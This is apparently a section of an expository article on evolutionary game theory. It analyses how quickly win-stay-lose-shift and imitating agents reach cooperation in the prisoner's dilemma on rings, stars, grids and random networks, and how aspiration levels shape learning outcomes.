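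To reach full cooperation, the population has to go from 50 defectors to none against this pull, and the odds get worse as defectors become rare. With ten defectors among 100 agents, 95% of the meetings that change anything add a defector and 5% remove two. With two defectors left, the figures are 99.5% and 0.5%.

For small populations, we can calculate exactly how many meetings it takes, on average, until everyone cooperates. If everyone starts by defecting, it takes 17 meetings for 4 agents, about 520 for 10 and about 48,000 for 20. In larger populations, each additional agent multiplies the wait by roughly 1.52, so 100 agents need about 4 × 10¹⁹ meetings, which would take more than a million years at a million meetings per second.

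### Why a ring is fast

In a study of coordination among agents who could interact only with some of the others, *The Impact of Locality and Authority on Emergent Conventions*, Kittock (1994) also simulated the prisoner's dilemma under the pairwise rule. According to Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle*, the time until everyone cooperated grew like a power of the number of agents, n, on a ring but exponentially on a fully linked network. Kittock conjectured that this holds in general, and Dyer, Goldberg, Greenhill and colleagues (2002) proved it in *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. They showed that a ring needs at most on the order of n log n meetings, and a fully linked network at least on the order of 1.1ⁿ. For 100 agents, 1.1ⁿ is about 14,000, but the actual wait is far longer.

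These results measure time in meetings. *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees* (Mossel and Roch, 2007) uses clock time instead, with each edge producing an average of one meeting per unit of time. A ring of n agents then has n meetings per unit, so n log n meetings take only about log n units. A fully linked network has n(n − 1)/2 meetings per unit, but dividing an exponential wait by that number still leaves an exponential wait. The paper quotes the n log n result as clock time without converting it, so the figure is a correct but very loose upper limit.

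The ring reaches full cooperation quickly because groups of defectors have little contact with cooperators. Ten adjacent defectors on a ring have two edges to cooperators, where a meeting adds a defector, and nine edges among themselves, where a meeting removes two. In a fully linked population of 100, ten defectors have 900 edges to cooperators and only 45 among themselves.

The number of defectors on a ring doesn't always fall on average, because a lone defector can only grow into a pair. Dyer and colleagues therefore used a different measure of the distance from full cooperation. Dyer and Mohanaraj later found a simpler one, which gives each run of defectors a weight that depends on its length. If a lone defector counts as 1 and a longer run as half its length, growing from one defector to two adds nothing, and the total weight never rises on average. With slightly adjusted weights, the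 total falls on average by at least a fraction ω/n per meeting, where ω is a small constant. The total starts at n or less, so it takes about (n/ω) log n meetings to bring it below 1, the weight of a single defector.

No rule could be much faster if everyone starts by defecting, because each agent must have at least one meeting before it can switch. If meetings are random, it takes about ½n log n of them to include every agent, or about 230 in a population of 100. Shoham and Tennenholtz used the same kind of argument to set a lower limit on the time any rule needs.

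How quickly a ring reaches full cooperation also depends on how readily defectors switch. Dyer and Mohanaraj studied a variant, Rational Pavlov, in which each agent cooperates after mutual defection only with probability p. This makes the agents harder for a permanent defector to exploit. They proved that the ring still needs only on the order of n log n meetings if p is at least 0.870, but that the number of meetings grows exponentially if p is small enough and everyone starts by defecting. In their simulations, which ran for up to 43 million meetings, the time to full cooperation rose steeply as p fell from 0.6 to 0.5. If p is 0, defectors never switch, and a single defector converts the whole ring to defection in about n²/2 meetings.

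In another variant, the two agents decide together, so with probability p both switch to cooperation, and otherwise neither does. The steep change then came at a p between 0.3 and 0.4. When agents decide separately, both switch with probability p², which is between 0.25 and 0.36 at the steep change. These ranges are similar, which suggests that the change depends on how often two defectors switch together. If only one switches, its partner is still a defector, and meeting that partner again would make the agent defect again.

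### Sparse networks can be slow

The number of connections can't fully explain how long a network takes to reach cooperation. Cooperation is fast on the ring, which has few connections, and slow on the fully linked network, which has many. A star doesn't fit this pattern. With one central agent and 20 outer agents, or leaves, it has 20 edges, one fewer than a ring of 21 agents.

The number of defecting leaves can change only while the centre defects. If a defecting centre meets a cooperating leaf, that leaf becomes a defector. If it meets a defecting leaf, both switch to cooperating. The centre then cooperates until it meets another defecting leaf, which makes the centre defect again without changing the number of defecting leaves. When fewer than half the leaves defect, that number is therefore more likely to rise than to fall. Getting from one half to zero takes about 2²⁰ (roughly a million)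 changes on average.

One could still blame the centre, which is linked to everybody. Mossel and Roch ruled out this explanation with a network called a caterpillar, a row of stars with their centres joined in a line. Each centre has d neighbours, and d stays the same however many stars the row contains. A single star would get rid of its defectors after a time that depends only on d. For the wait to grow exponentially with the length of the row, stars that have become cooperative must keep catching defection again from other stars. The proof has three steps:

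1. **Defection lasts within a star.** Mossel and Roch count a star as defecting if at least about a quarter of its leaves defect. As long as fewer than about a third do, each change in their number is at least twice as likely to be a rise as a fall. The chance that a defecting star stops defecting within d⁶ units of time shrinks exponentially as d grows.
2. **Defection spreads between stars.** Six meetings in the right order are enough to produce three defecting leaves in a star two places further along. From there, defection has at least a one-in-three chance of spreading to about a third of that star's leaves. All this is unlikely to happen in any one period of d⁶ units, but it is almost certain to happen at some point in d¹⁰⁰ such periods. If d is large enough, the original star will very probably keep defecting throughout.
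3. **Defection survives along the row.** Picture a diagram with the row of stars running across the page and time running upwards. Links lead from each small group of stars to the neighbouring groups at the next point in time, and a link is open if defection passes along it. Each link is open with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d/100).

The diagram is a case of directed percolation, a standard model of liquid seeping in one direction through channels that are open or blocked at random. Defection can die out only if blocked links form a barrier across the whole width of the diagram. A longer row needs a longer barrier, so the chance of one at any given time falls exponentially with the number of stars. Mossel and Roch bound the number of possible barriers and conclude that defection almost certainly survives for a time exponential in the length of the row. The real network has at least as much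 defection as the percolation model, so it takes at least as long to reach full cooperation.

A caterpillar is a tree, a connected network without loops, so it joins its agents with as few edges as possible. Reaching full cooperation can therefore take exponentially long even when the network has this few edges and no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours. A defector at the centre of a star can turn many cooperators into defectors before it meets another defector, but this cannot happen on a ring, where no agent has more than two neighbours.

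The proof needs a very large d, however. With the exponents that Mossel and Roch chose for convenience, one of the inequalities in the second step holds only once d reaches nearly two million. Slow convergence may well begin at far smaller values, but the proof doesn't show where.

Their other theorem covers networks in which every group of agents has many links to the rest. Let B be the number of edges between defectors and cooperators, and I the number of edges among defectors. A meeting between a defector and a cooperator adds one defector, and a meeting between two defectors removes two, so the number of defectors rises on average whenever B is greater than 2I. Mossel and Roch proved that the wait until everyone cooperates is exponential if B exceeds 2I by a clear margin for every group of defectors within a wide enough range of sizes. This condition holds on a fully linked network for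 all groups up to nearly half the population, and on some random networks for smaller groups.

Caterpillars don't meet this condition because a block of neighbouring stars has at most two edges leading out of it, so they needed a separate proof. A square grid with four neighbours per agent doesn't meet it either. A 10 by 10 block of defectors has 40 edges to cooperators and 180 inside it, so it shrinks on average. This alone doesn't make the grid fast, since scattered defectors can still multiply. In 2011, Dyer and Mohanaraj listed as an open question whether Rational Pavlov is fast on any network with an average of more than two neighbours per agent.

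### What if the order of meetings is not random?

Random meetings are essential to the guarantee of eventual cooperation. Istrate, Marathe and Ravi show this in *Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, where an opponent of cooperation decides who meets whom. Take again the line of three agents in which the first two cooperate and the third defects. If agents 2 and 3 meet, then agents 1 and 2, and so on in turn, the line goes through these states:

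CCD → CDD → DDD → DCC → DDC → DDD → CCD

After six meetings, it is back where it started.

The opponent can prevent full cooperation in the same way on every connected network with at least two edges. It needs a repeating order in which any two successive meetings have exactly one agent in common. Full cooperation can only happen when the last two defectors meet each other. In the meeting just before that, one of them would have met a third agent, and two agents who have just met always take the same action. The third agent would therefore be defecting too, so the other two couldn't be the last defectors. Istrate and colleagues show that the opponent can always find such an order that uses no edge more than twice per repetition. Using each edge exactly once per repetition is enough on any network that contains a loop of four or more agents, which includes every square grid.

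The opponent is much weaker if it can choose only one of the two agents, and that agent then picks a neighbour at random. If every agent gets one turn per round in a fixed order, everyone eventually cooperates on any network without isolated agents, because there is always some series of partner choices that leads to full cooperation, and it will eventually occur by chance. An opponent with more freedom can still prevent cooperation on certain networks. On a triangle, it can do so by choosing who goes next based on what the agents are currently doing, and on a star, by giving some agents extra turns.

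Such networks are exceptions. On almost all large random networks with enough edges to leave no agent isolated, full cooperation is practically certain in the long run, provided the opponent can't neglect any agent for too long. With an even number of agents, these networks can almost always be divided into pairs of neighbours. If every agent happens to keep choosing the other member of its pair for long enough, each pair meets at least twice, which is enough to make any pair cooperate.

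The proof that cooperation arrives when agents meet in a fixed order gives only an exponential upper limit on the wait. In simulations on rings, Istrate and colleagues found that fixed orders were about as fast as random meetings. The average wait rose from about 2.5 rounds with 4 agents to about 20 rounds with 1,024, or by roughly two rounds each time the population doubled. This fits the n log n result for random meetings, but they could not prove that the same result holds for fixed orders.

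### When the wait is longer than any practical horizon

All 100 agents in a fully linked network will eventually cooperate, but anyone who watches them for a realistic length of time will see about half of them defecting. Mossel and Roch therefore expect a slow system to stagnate in a "metastable" state, one that is temporary in theory but lasts so long that it looks permanent. A simulation that stops with half the population defecting is consistent with the theorem, and the simulated level still matters because the waiting time is as much a part of the model's outcome as the final state.

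Populations can also take a very long time to settle under other rules. *Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2023) covers several games that must end in either total cooperation or total defection. In simulations, the time needed to reach one of these outcomes rose sharply at certain parameter values and became "astronomical" in larger populations. According to the study, this explains how cooperation and defection can coexist for so long.

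Cooperation by 90% of agents would be enough for most purposes, and a fully linked network reaches it much sooner than full cooperation. The wait still grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the population has to move against the pull towards 50% cooperation for most of the way. Each additional agent multiplies the wait by about 1.26, compared with 1.52 for full cooperation.

Full cooperation is also fragile on such a network. If one of the 100 agents defects by mistake when everyone is cooperating, the next agent it meets also starts to defect. In more than 99% of cases, defection then spreads until about half the population defects, and the long wait for full cooperation starts again. On a ring, the effects of a single mistake usually disappear after a number of meetings proportional to n.

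## How do other personalities change the outcome?

Pavlovian agents judge an action by their own payoff. Szilagyi compares them with four other personalities (a much narrower sense of the word than in the character descriptions that researchers give to language models):

- A **greedy** agent copies the action of its best-paid neighbour.
- A **conformist** copies the majority of its neighbours.
- An **accountant** has a probability of cooperating that depends on the average payoff from its past actions.
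- An agent with a **fixed probability** never changes it. If the probability is 0 or 1, the agent always takes the same action.

The size of the neighbourhood affects these agents very differently:

| Personality | Everyone is a neighbour | Up to eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian | Fluctuates around 0.180, or freezes at a higher level after a start above 0.695 | Final level rises gradually with the starting ratio |
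| Greedy | Everyone defects after one round | From almost no cooperation to more than 90%, depending on the payoffs |
| Conformist | Everyone joins the initial majority after one round | Stays near one half after an even start |
| Accountant | No result reported | Everyone eventually defects |
| Fixed probability | Stays near the average probability | Stays near the average probability |

The payoffs in the Pavlovian row are C = 2x − 1 and D = 2x − 0.5, as before.

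Conformists ignore payoffs, so they act the same whether or not the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In Szilagyi's run with eight neighbours and half the agents cooperating at the start, 49% cooperated after 100 rounds, and cooperators and defectors had formed intertwined clusters. Szilagyi's statement that the proportion of cooperators doesn't change substantially depends on this even start. If a random 60% of agents cooperate instead, and agents with evenly split neighbours keep their action, about 73% cooperate in the next round.

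If accountants have eight neighbours and about half of them cooperate at first, they form clusters of cooperators after an uneven start. The agents at the borders receive lower and lower payoffs and eventually defect, so the clusters shrink until everyone defects after several thousand rounds. The same outcome seems likely if all agents are neighbours, because defection then gives a higher payoff in every round.

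### Why greedy agents need a small neighbourhood

When everyone is a neighbour, all cooperators receive C(x) and all defectors receive D(x), which is higher. The agent with the highest payoff is therefore always a defector, and every cooperator copies it. One defector among 10,000 agents is enough to make everyone defect in the next round.

In a small neighbourhood, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators can earn more than a defector with few cooperators to exploit. A greedy agent between them copies the cooperator, although it would earn more by defecting.

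Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known model of this kind in 1992. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, describes a version with R = 1, S = 0 and a P so close to zero that we can ignore it, which leaves only T to vary. Each agent adds up its payoffs from eight neighbours, and then all agents simultaneously copy whoever has the highest total among themselves and their neighbours. These are the totals where a large block of cooperators meets a large block of defectors:

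| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Total payoff | Total if T = 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one row behind the edge | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defector on a straight edge | 3 | 3T | 4.95 |
| Defector at an outer corner of its block | 5 | 5T | 8.25 |

A defector on a straight edge earns 3T and the cooperators opposite earn 5, so the defector copies them and cooperators advance when T is below 5/3. A corner defector earns 5T, but the cooperators around it have neighbours who earn 8, so they start defecting only when T is above 8/5. Between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors advance at corners and cooperators advance along straight edges.

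Nowak reports that in this narrow range, clusters constantly grow, collide and break up, while the share of cooperators stays close to 0.30 from most starting points. Cooperators dominate below 8/5 and defectors dominate above 5/3, but in both cases the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting point.

In the 1992 model, each agent also plays against itself. This adds 1 to every cooperator's total and nothing to a defector's, so the range becomes 9/5 to 2. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter that replicates the model, uses T = 1.85 and gives a cooperation ratio of about 0.318.

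### One defector among greedy cooperators

Szilagyi used the payoffs C = x and D = 1.65x for greedy agents with up to eight neighbours. Away from the edges of the grid, these payoffs are one eighth of Nowak's totals for T = 1.65, so the agents make the same choices as Nowak's.

A single defector in the middle of a population of cooperators earns 13.2 on Nowak's scale, and its eight neighbours copy it. The corners of the resulting three-by-three block earn 8.25, so the block grows to five by five. The defectors in the middle of each side then earn 4.95 and copy the cooperators facing them, who earn 5. The pattern then keeps growing at its corners and breaking up along its sides, producing symmetrical shapes that repeat at different sizes.

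The cooperation ratio oscillates around 0.29, and it also reached 0.29 after a random start with 90% cooperators. Nowak reports about 0.30 for both cases.

The result for greedy agents depends on the payoffs. With C = 5x − 1 and D = 5x − 0.5, Szilagyi's greedy agents started at 90% cooperation and ended between 91% and 92%. Each additional cooperating neighbour adds 0.625 to an agent's payoff, while defecting adds only 0.5, so a cooperator with just one more cooperating neighbour than a defector earns more than that defector.

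### Does cooperation depend on simultaneous updating?

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that no common clock makes people and animals all act at once. They repeated Nowak and May's experiment with one defector at the centre of a 99 by 99 grid. With simultaneous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical pattern. When agents updated one at a time in random order, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, and this happened whenever the grid started with at least one defector.

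Nowak replies with a simulation in which agents also update one at a time, but with T = 1.59. In it, a three-by-three block of cooperators spreads through a population of defectors. Nowak adds that under most rules with an element of chance, cooperators and defectors can coexist for an extremely long time, although the symmetrical patterns disappear.

The two results are compatible because they use different values of the temptation T. Huberman and Glance could reproduce the symmetrical pattern only for values of T at which defectors advance at corners and cooperators advance along straight edges. Random updating makes straight edges uneven, and the extra corners favour defectors. At T = 1.59, a corner defector earns 7.95, just short of the 8 it would need to spread.

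The objection therefore refutes the claim that cooperation always settles at about 30%, but not the claim that local imitation can sustain cooperation. Huberman and Glance also found that cooperation was higher when agents responded to outdated payoffs, and that longer delays raised it further. Agents that update at different times therefore need not all end up defecting if their information about payoffs is delayed.

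### Which local arrangements sustain cooperation?

A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears after one round. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 3 and the highest-scoring defector beside the block earns 2T, so the block grows if T is below 3/2 and vanishes if T is above 3/2.

A three-by-three block is much more durable. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* gives its payoffs as 8 in the centre, 5 on the sides and 3 at the corners, compared with at most 3T for the defectors around it. All eight outer cooperators are next to the central one, so they keep cooperating as long as 8 exceeds 3T, even if they earn less than the defectors. The block grows if T is below 5/3, stays as it is between 5/3 and 8/3, and shrinks above 8/3. An accountant at a corner of the block would have to rely on its own poor record alone.

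The study ran 1,000 simulations for each value of T on a grid with joined edges and on a random network. Both had 10,000 agents with eight neighbours each, half of whom cooperated at the start. These are the average cooperation ratios after 99 rounds:

| T | Grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| 1.15 | 0.882 | 0.635 |
| 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
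| 1.70 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

Even when the temptation payoff T is low, thin lines of defectors keep the grid from reaching full cooperation. In a line one cell wide, each defector has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6T, while the cooperators beside it earn 5.

The value of 0.209 at T = 1.65 is lower than Nowak's 0.30, probably because the runs were too short. Clusters of cooperators were still growing at the end of the runs, and the results varied widely between them (standard deviation 0.14).

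When T is above 5/3, the only cooperators left on the grid are in solid rectangles of at least three by three. These blocks are very rare, with about 226 in 1,000 runs at T = 1.70 and eight at T = 2. A random start seldom produces one that survives, because other cooperators nearby raise the payoffs of the defectors around it.

The study concludes that cooperation collapses near 5/3 because smaller and less regular clusters stop growing, while the rectangles can still grow. This fits the drop between 1.55 and 1.65. But the ratio falls about a thousandfold between 1.66 and 1.67, where the rectangles stop growing too, so the end of their growth must be part of the explanation.

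On the random network, an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other, so compact blocks can't form. At high temptations, the surviving clusters are mostly stars, in which a central cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours, or pairs of linked stars. The centre earns 8, so its neighbours keep cooperating although each earns only 1, and the star can last. It can't spread, because the defectors beyond those neighbours earn T and have no reason to copy them.

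Stars also rarely form. A centre with m cooperating neighbours earns m, while a neighbour that still defects and has q cooperating neighbours earns qT. That neighbour can copy the centre only if m is more than qT, and this condition is harder to meet as T rises.

The grid sustains far more cooperation at moderate temptations, although agents have the same number of neighbours in both networks. At temptations above 5/3, the random network has slightly more cooperation, but the levels are so low that the difference hardly matters. All the random-network runs used the same network, so they don't show how much the results vary between random networks.

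### When payoffs have only a slight influence

Greedy agents always copy whoever has the highest payoff, however small the difference. Mathematical results are easier to obtain under weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect whom an agent copies. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews this theory.

Its best-known result concerns the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit b. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. In each step, a random agent gives up its action and copies a neighbour, with a slightly higher chance of copying one with a higher payoff. If every agent has k neighbours, full cooperation is stable when

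b/c > k

The rule assumes weak selection, an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for every agent, and no triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each other. It also depends on how agents copy. Ohtsuki and colleagues, who published the rule in 2006, found a higher threshold of k + 2 when an agent's own action competes with those of its neighbours.

Szilagyi's payoffs C = 2x − 1 and D = 2x − 0.5 are equivalent, for imitators, to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 0.5, because imitators respond only to differences between payoffs. The ratio b/c is 4, which is exactly the threshold for four neighbours and well below the eight-neighbour threshold.

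Among greedy agents with eight neighbours, cooperation can spread at a b/c below the threshold of 8. On a straight edge between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator earns an average of 5b/8 − c per neighbour and the defector opposite earns 3b/8, so cooperators advance whenever b/c is above 4. The comparison with the threshold of 8 is only rough, because many of an agent's neighbours on this grid are also neighbours of each other.

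According to the textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Roca and colleagues found in 2009 that copying the neighbour with the highest payoff favoured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma more than any other rule they studied. Results for greedy agents, which follow this rule, are therefore weak evidence about imitation in general.

### Mixed populations

Szilagyi also simulated mixed populations with the payoffs C = x and D = 1.65x, up to eight neighbours and 90% cooperators at the start. From the least cooperation to the most, they were:

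1. 97% greedy and 3% Pavlovian
2. 97% greedy and 3% conformist
3. 45% greedy, 45% conformist and 10% Pavlovian

Szilagyi gives no explanation for this order, but the high starting ratio of cooperators probably matters. Most conformists begin with a cooperating majority around them, so they keep cooperating and support the greedy cooperators nearby. If most agents defected at the start, conformists would probably help preserve defection.

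The payoffs are also unusual for Pavlovian agents because neither is ever negative. The agents therefore lock into one action, and some become permanent defectors that their greedy neighbours can copy. A test of Pavlovian agents in a mixed population would need payoffs that can also be negative.

A single agent can also combine personalities. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012), agents imitate only when dissatisfied.

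### From the prisoner's dilemma to other games

When Zhao and colleagues raised S step by step, they tested greedy agents as well as Pavlovian ones. The game changes three times along the way:

| Game | Order of payoffs |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P |
| Benevolent chicken | T > S > R > P |
| Leader | S > T > R > P |

For greedy agents, the largest change came between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Their cooperation ratio settled at a constant level in the prisoner's dilemma but oscillated regularly in the games with a higher S. The ratio for Pavlovian agents settled in all four games, and its final level moved in only one direction as S rose.

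Zhao and colleagues' most detailed figures for greedy agents do not come from a prisoner's dilemma. They cover values of S from 0.01 to 1.99, and P appears to be 0, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if S were negative. The cooperation ratios of 0.28 to 0.39 in this range are similar to Nowak's 0.30, but they come from the game of chicken.

These figures still show how greedy agents respond to payoffs. The ratio is about 0.31 when S is 0.01, falls slightly below 0.30 when S is between 0.5 and 0.9, and then rises to about 0.39, so raising the payoff for cooperation can reduce cooperation. The results for S = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 are identical to four decimal places because a greedy agent changes its choice only when a different neighbour gets the highest payoff. Varying the starting ratio from 0.20 to 0.90 made almost no difference.

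The changes can be much more abrupt. In *N-Person Games with Crossing Externalities*, Szilagyi (2009) simulated 250,000 greedy agents in games where cooperation pays more at some values of x and defection at others. In the leader game, the final ratio jumped several times between 0.64 and 0.90 as P rose from 1.72 to 1.75. None of these games is a prisoner's dilemma either.

### Effects of personality and effects of neighbourhood

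Some differences between personalities don't depend on the neighbourhood. Adding the same amount to every payoff can change what Pavlovian agents do, but it never changes which neighbour a greedy agent copies, and conformists don't respond to payoffs. Pavlovian agents can also leave total defection if P is negative, while greedy agents and conformists can't because they have no cooperator to copy.

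Greedy agents can sustain cooperation only if neighbourhoods are local, and they sustain much more of it at moderate temptations if neighbours share neighbours, as on a grid. Conformists also need local neighbourhoods for cooperation and defection to both survive. Pavlovian agents don't need local neighbourhoods to sustain cooperation, since about 18% of them cooperate even when everyone is a neighbour.

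The ever-changing mixture with about 30% cooperators requires a particular grid as well as greedy agents. With four neighbours per agent, Nowak found a similar balance only when the temptation T was between 4/3 and 3/2. On a hexagonal grid, where each agent has six neighbours, no value of T produced such a balance, although cooperators and defectors could still coexist in more static patterns.

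## How does an agent's standard of satisfaction change the outcome?

A Pavlovian agent compares its payoff with an aspiration level, A, rather than with its neighbours' payoffs, as a greedy agent does. It counts an action as a success if the payoff is at least A. In the earlier models, A was zero. Adding an amount k to every payoff has the same effect as lowering A by k.

### Three aspiration levels in one game

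Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and let agents follow the pairwise rule, except that they now switch after any payoff below A. The table shows what happens at an aspiration level below P, one between P and R, and one above R:

| A | Satisfying payoffs | Two agents on their own | Large, fully linked population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | T, R, P | A mixed pair becomes two defectors; other pairs never change | Everyone ends up defecting |
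| 2 | T, R | Both cooperate within two rounds | About 50% cooperate for a very long time |
| 3.5 | T | They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | About 38% cooperate |

When A = 0.5, the only disappointing payoff is S, which an agent gets for cooperating with a defector, so only cooperators switch. When A = 3.5, even mutual cooperation is disappointing, so every cooperator switches, while defectors switch only after meeting another defector. If agents meet at random and a share c of them cooperates, the losses and gains of cooperators balance when c = (1 − c)², or c ≈ 0.382.

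Only the middle level lets agents leave mutual defection and then keep mutual cooperation.

### Locking into cooperation by chance

The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published a model in 2002 in which two agents with an aspiration level learn gradually. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated it and explained its behaviour. After each round, an agent works out a stimulus s, which is its payoff minus A, divided by the largest distance between A and any of the four payoffs. If q is the probability of the action it just took and l is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

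- after a satisfying payoff, the new q is q + ls(1 − q)
- after a disappointing payoff, the new q is q + lsq, which is lower because s is negative

Each step covers only part of the distance to 0 or 1, so the model needs no clamping.

With the payoffs above and A = 2, the stimuli for T, R, P and S are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Suppose both agents start with a probability of cooperating, p, of 0.5 and have a learning rate of 0.5. Here is one possible run:

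| Round | p before | What both agents do | Chance of this | p after | Chance that neither defects again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Defect | 25% | 0.625 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.625 | Cooperate | 39% | 0.719 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.719 | Cooperate | 52% | 0.789 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.789 | Cooperate | 62% | 0.842 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.842 | Cooperate | 71% | 0.881 | 37% |

Each round of mutual cooperation makes the next one more likely. If one agent defects in round 6, it receives T and its partner receives S, and both values of p drop by half to 0.44. The agents then need another lucky run of mutual cooperation, and many runs can fail before one lasts forever.

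The average change hides this. When both agents have the same p, the expected change in p is

l(1 − p)(½ − p − p²)

which is zero at p = 0.37 and at p = 1. Between these values it is negative. At p = 0.9, for example, both agents cooperate 81% of the time and p rises by 0.025, but 18% of the time one of them defects and p falls by 0.45. The average movement is therefore downwards, although the most likely movement is upwards, and there is a 44% chance that neither agent ever defects again.

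Macy and Flache called a point like 0.37 a self-correcting equilibrium and a point like p = 1 a self-reinforcing one. Izquierdo and colleagues show that agents can stay near the first for a time and then settle permanently at the second. They had proved in 2007 that if the aspiration level A lies between the payoffs for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R), two such agents are certain to approach permanent mutual cooperation, whatever their starting probabilities.

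How long this takes depends on the learning rate. In 1,000 simulations with a rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a rate of 1/16, p was still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. At that rate, a round of mutual cooperation moves p only 1/32 of the remaining distance to 1, so getting close to 1 takes a much longer run of cooperation. Starting from 0.37, the chance that both agents cooperate in every round is less than one in 10²¹. Slow learners can also get there through several runs interrupted by defection, but this is very unlikely too.

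With A = 0.5, mutual defection also satisfies both agents, so either it or mutual cooperation can become permanent. For a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting p of 0.9, Izquierdo and colleagues found that about 70% of pairs ended in cooperation and 30% in defection. With A = 3.5, no outcome satisfies both agents, so none can become permanent. The expected change in p is zero at p = 0.43, slightly above the temporary level for A = 2, but the agents keep fluctuating around this value indefinitely.

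Occasional mistakes make even the final states less stable. At A = 2, if each agent takes the wrong action once in a thousand rounds, a mistake interrupts mutual cooperation about every 500 rounds. Agents with a learning rate of 0.5 soon return to cooperation, but those with a rate of 0.25 usually take many rounds to do so. At A = 0.5, mistakes favour defection. An agent that accidentally defects against a cooperator receives T, which makes it more likely to defect again, while one that accidentally cooperates with a defector receives S, which pushes it back to defection. In the simulations with mistakes, pairs starting at p = 0.9 eventually spent most of their time defecting, although most would have locked into cooperation without mistakes.

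### Whose payoffs set the standard?

If the middle level works best, it matters whether agents could find it themselves. The results above are for fixed aspirations, though Macy and Flache also let them vary. *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998) examines when learning or natural selection could adjust the aspiration level so that agents who settle for "good enough" reach an efficient outcome. Its analysis of two-player, two-action games suggests that in many of them, rules based only on an agent's own payoff are not enough.

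Suppose two agents are defecting against each other. Their aspirations start at A = 0.5 and move gradually towards the payoffs they receive. Both receive 1 in every round, so their aspirations rise towards 1 and never pass it. They remain satisfied with mutual defection because they have never received a higher payoff.

*Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001) lets agents use another agent's payoff as their standard. Agents in a large population with no network meet in new random pairs every round. Before playing, the two partners compare what they earned in their previous games, which were usually against other opponents. The one who earned less switches its action, and then they play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone cooperates in the long run. If half the agents cooperate at first, the share of cooperators falls to 0.375 in the next round and then rises to 0.42,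 0.51, 0.62 and 0.72.

The result reverses if an agent compares its payoff with that of one random agent and then plays a different agent. From the same start, cooperation falls to 0.375, then 0.31, then 0.27, and eventually to zero. In both versions, a defector who earned P switches to cooperation after comparing itself with a cooperator who earned R. In the first version it then plays that same cooperator and both earn R, but in the second it plays a different agent, who may defect, and if it earns S it will probably switch back.

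Cooperation in the successful version can also survive some permanent defectors. When nearly everyone is defecting, a cooperator who has just earned R will convert its next partner unless that partner is a permanent defector, and both will then earn R. So if permanent defectors make up a share δ of the population, the number of agents earning R is multiplied by about 2(1 − δ) per round. It grows only if δ is below one half, which is also the limit Posch found for cooperation to persist. All this requires agents to know one other agent's payoff, which Pavlovian agents normally don't.

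### Dissatisfied agents who copy a neighbour

On a network, an aspiration level can also decide which agents are open to imitation. In the "win-stay-lose-learn" rule of Liu and colleagues, satisfied agents keep their action. A dissatisfied agent picks a random neighbour and copies its action with probability

1/(1 + e^((own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/0.1))

It will therefore almost always copy a neighbour who is clearly better paid and almost never one who is clearly worse paid.

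The agents occupy grids of between 100 by 100 and 400 by 400 cells, with joined edges and four neighbours each. Half of them cooperate at the start, and all update simultaneously. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = S = 0, with T between 1 and 2, so this is a borderline prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a defector brings no advantage. Here A is the average payoff per neighbour that an agent needs in order to be satisfied. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours averages n/4 and a defector nT/4, which gives the number of cooperating neighbours each needs:

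| A | Needed by a cooperator | Needed by a defector | Final cooperation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 at any T |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 at any T |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2, or 1 if T is at least 1.6 | About 0.7 up to T = 1.6, then low |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3, or 2 if T is at least 1.2 | Close to 1 up to T = 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4, 3 or 2, falling as T rises | Cooperation fails even just above T = 1 |

At A = 0.2, only agents surrounded by four defectors are dissatisfied. The defectors among them have only other defectors to copy, so only the cooperators switch. These cooperators make up 1/32 of the starting population, which accounts for the drop in the share of cooperators from 0.5 to 0.47. More than 90% of agents are satisfied, many of them because they exploit a cooperator.

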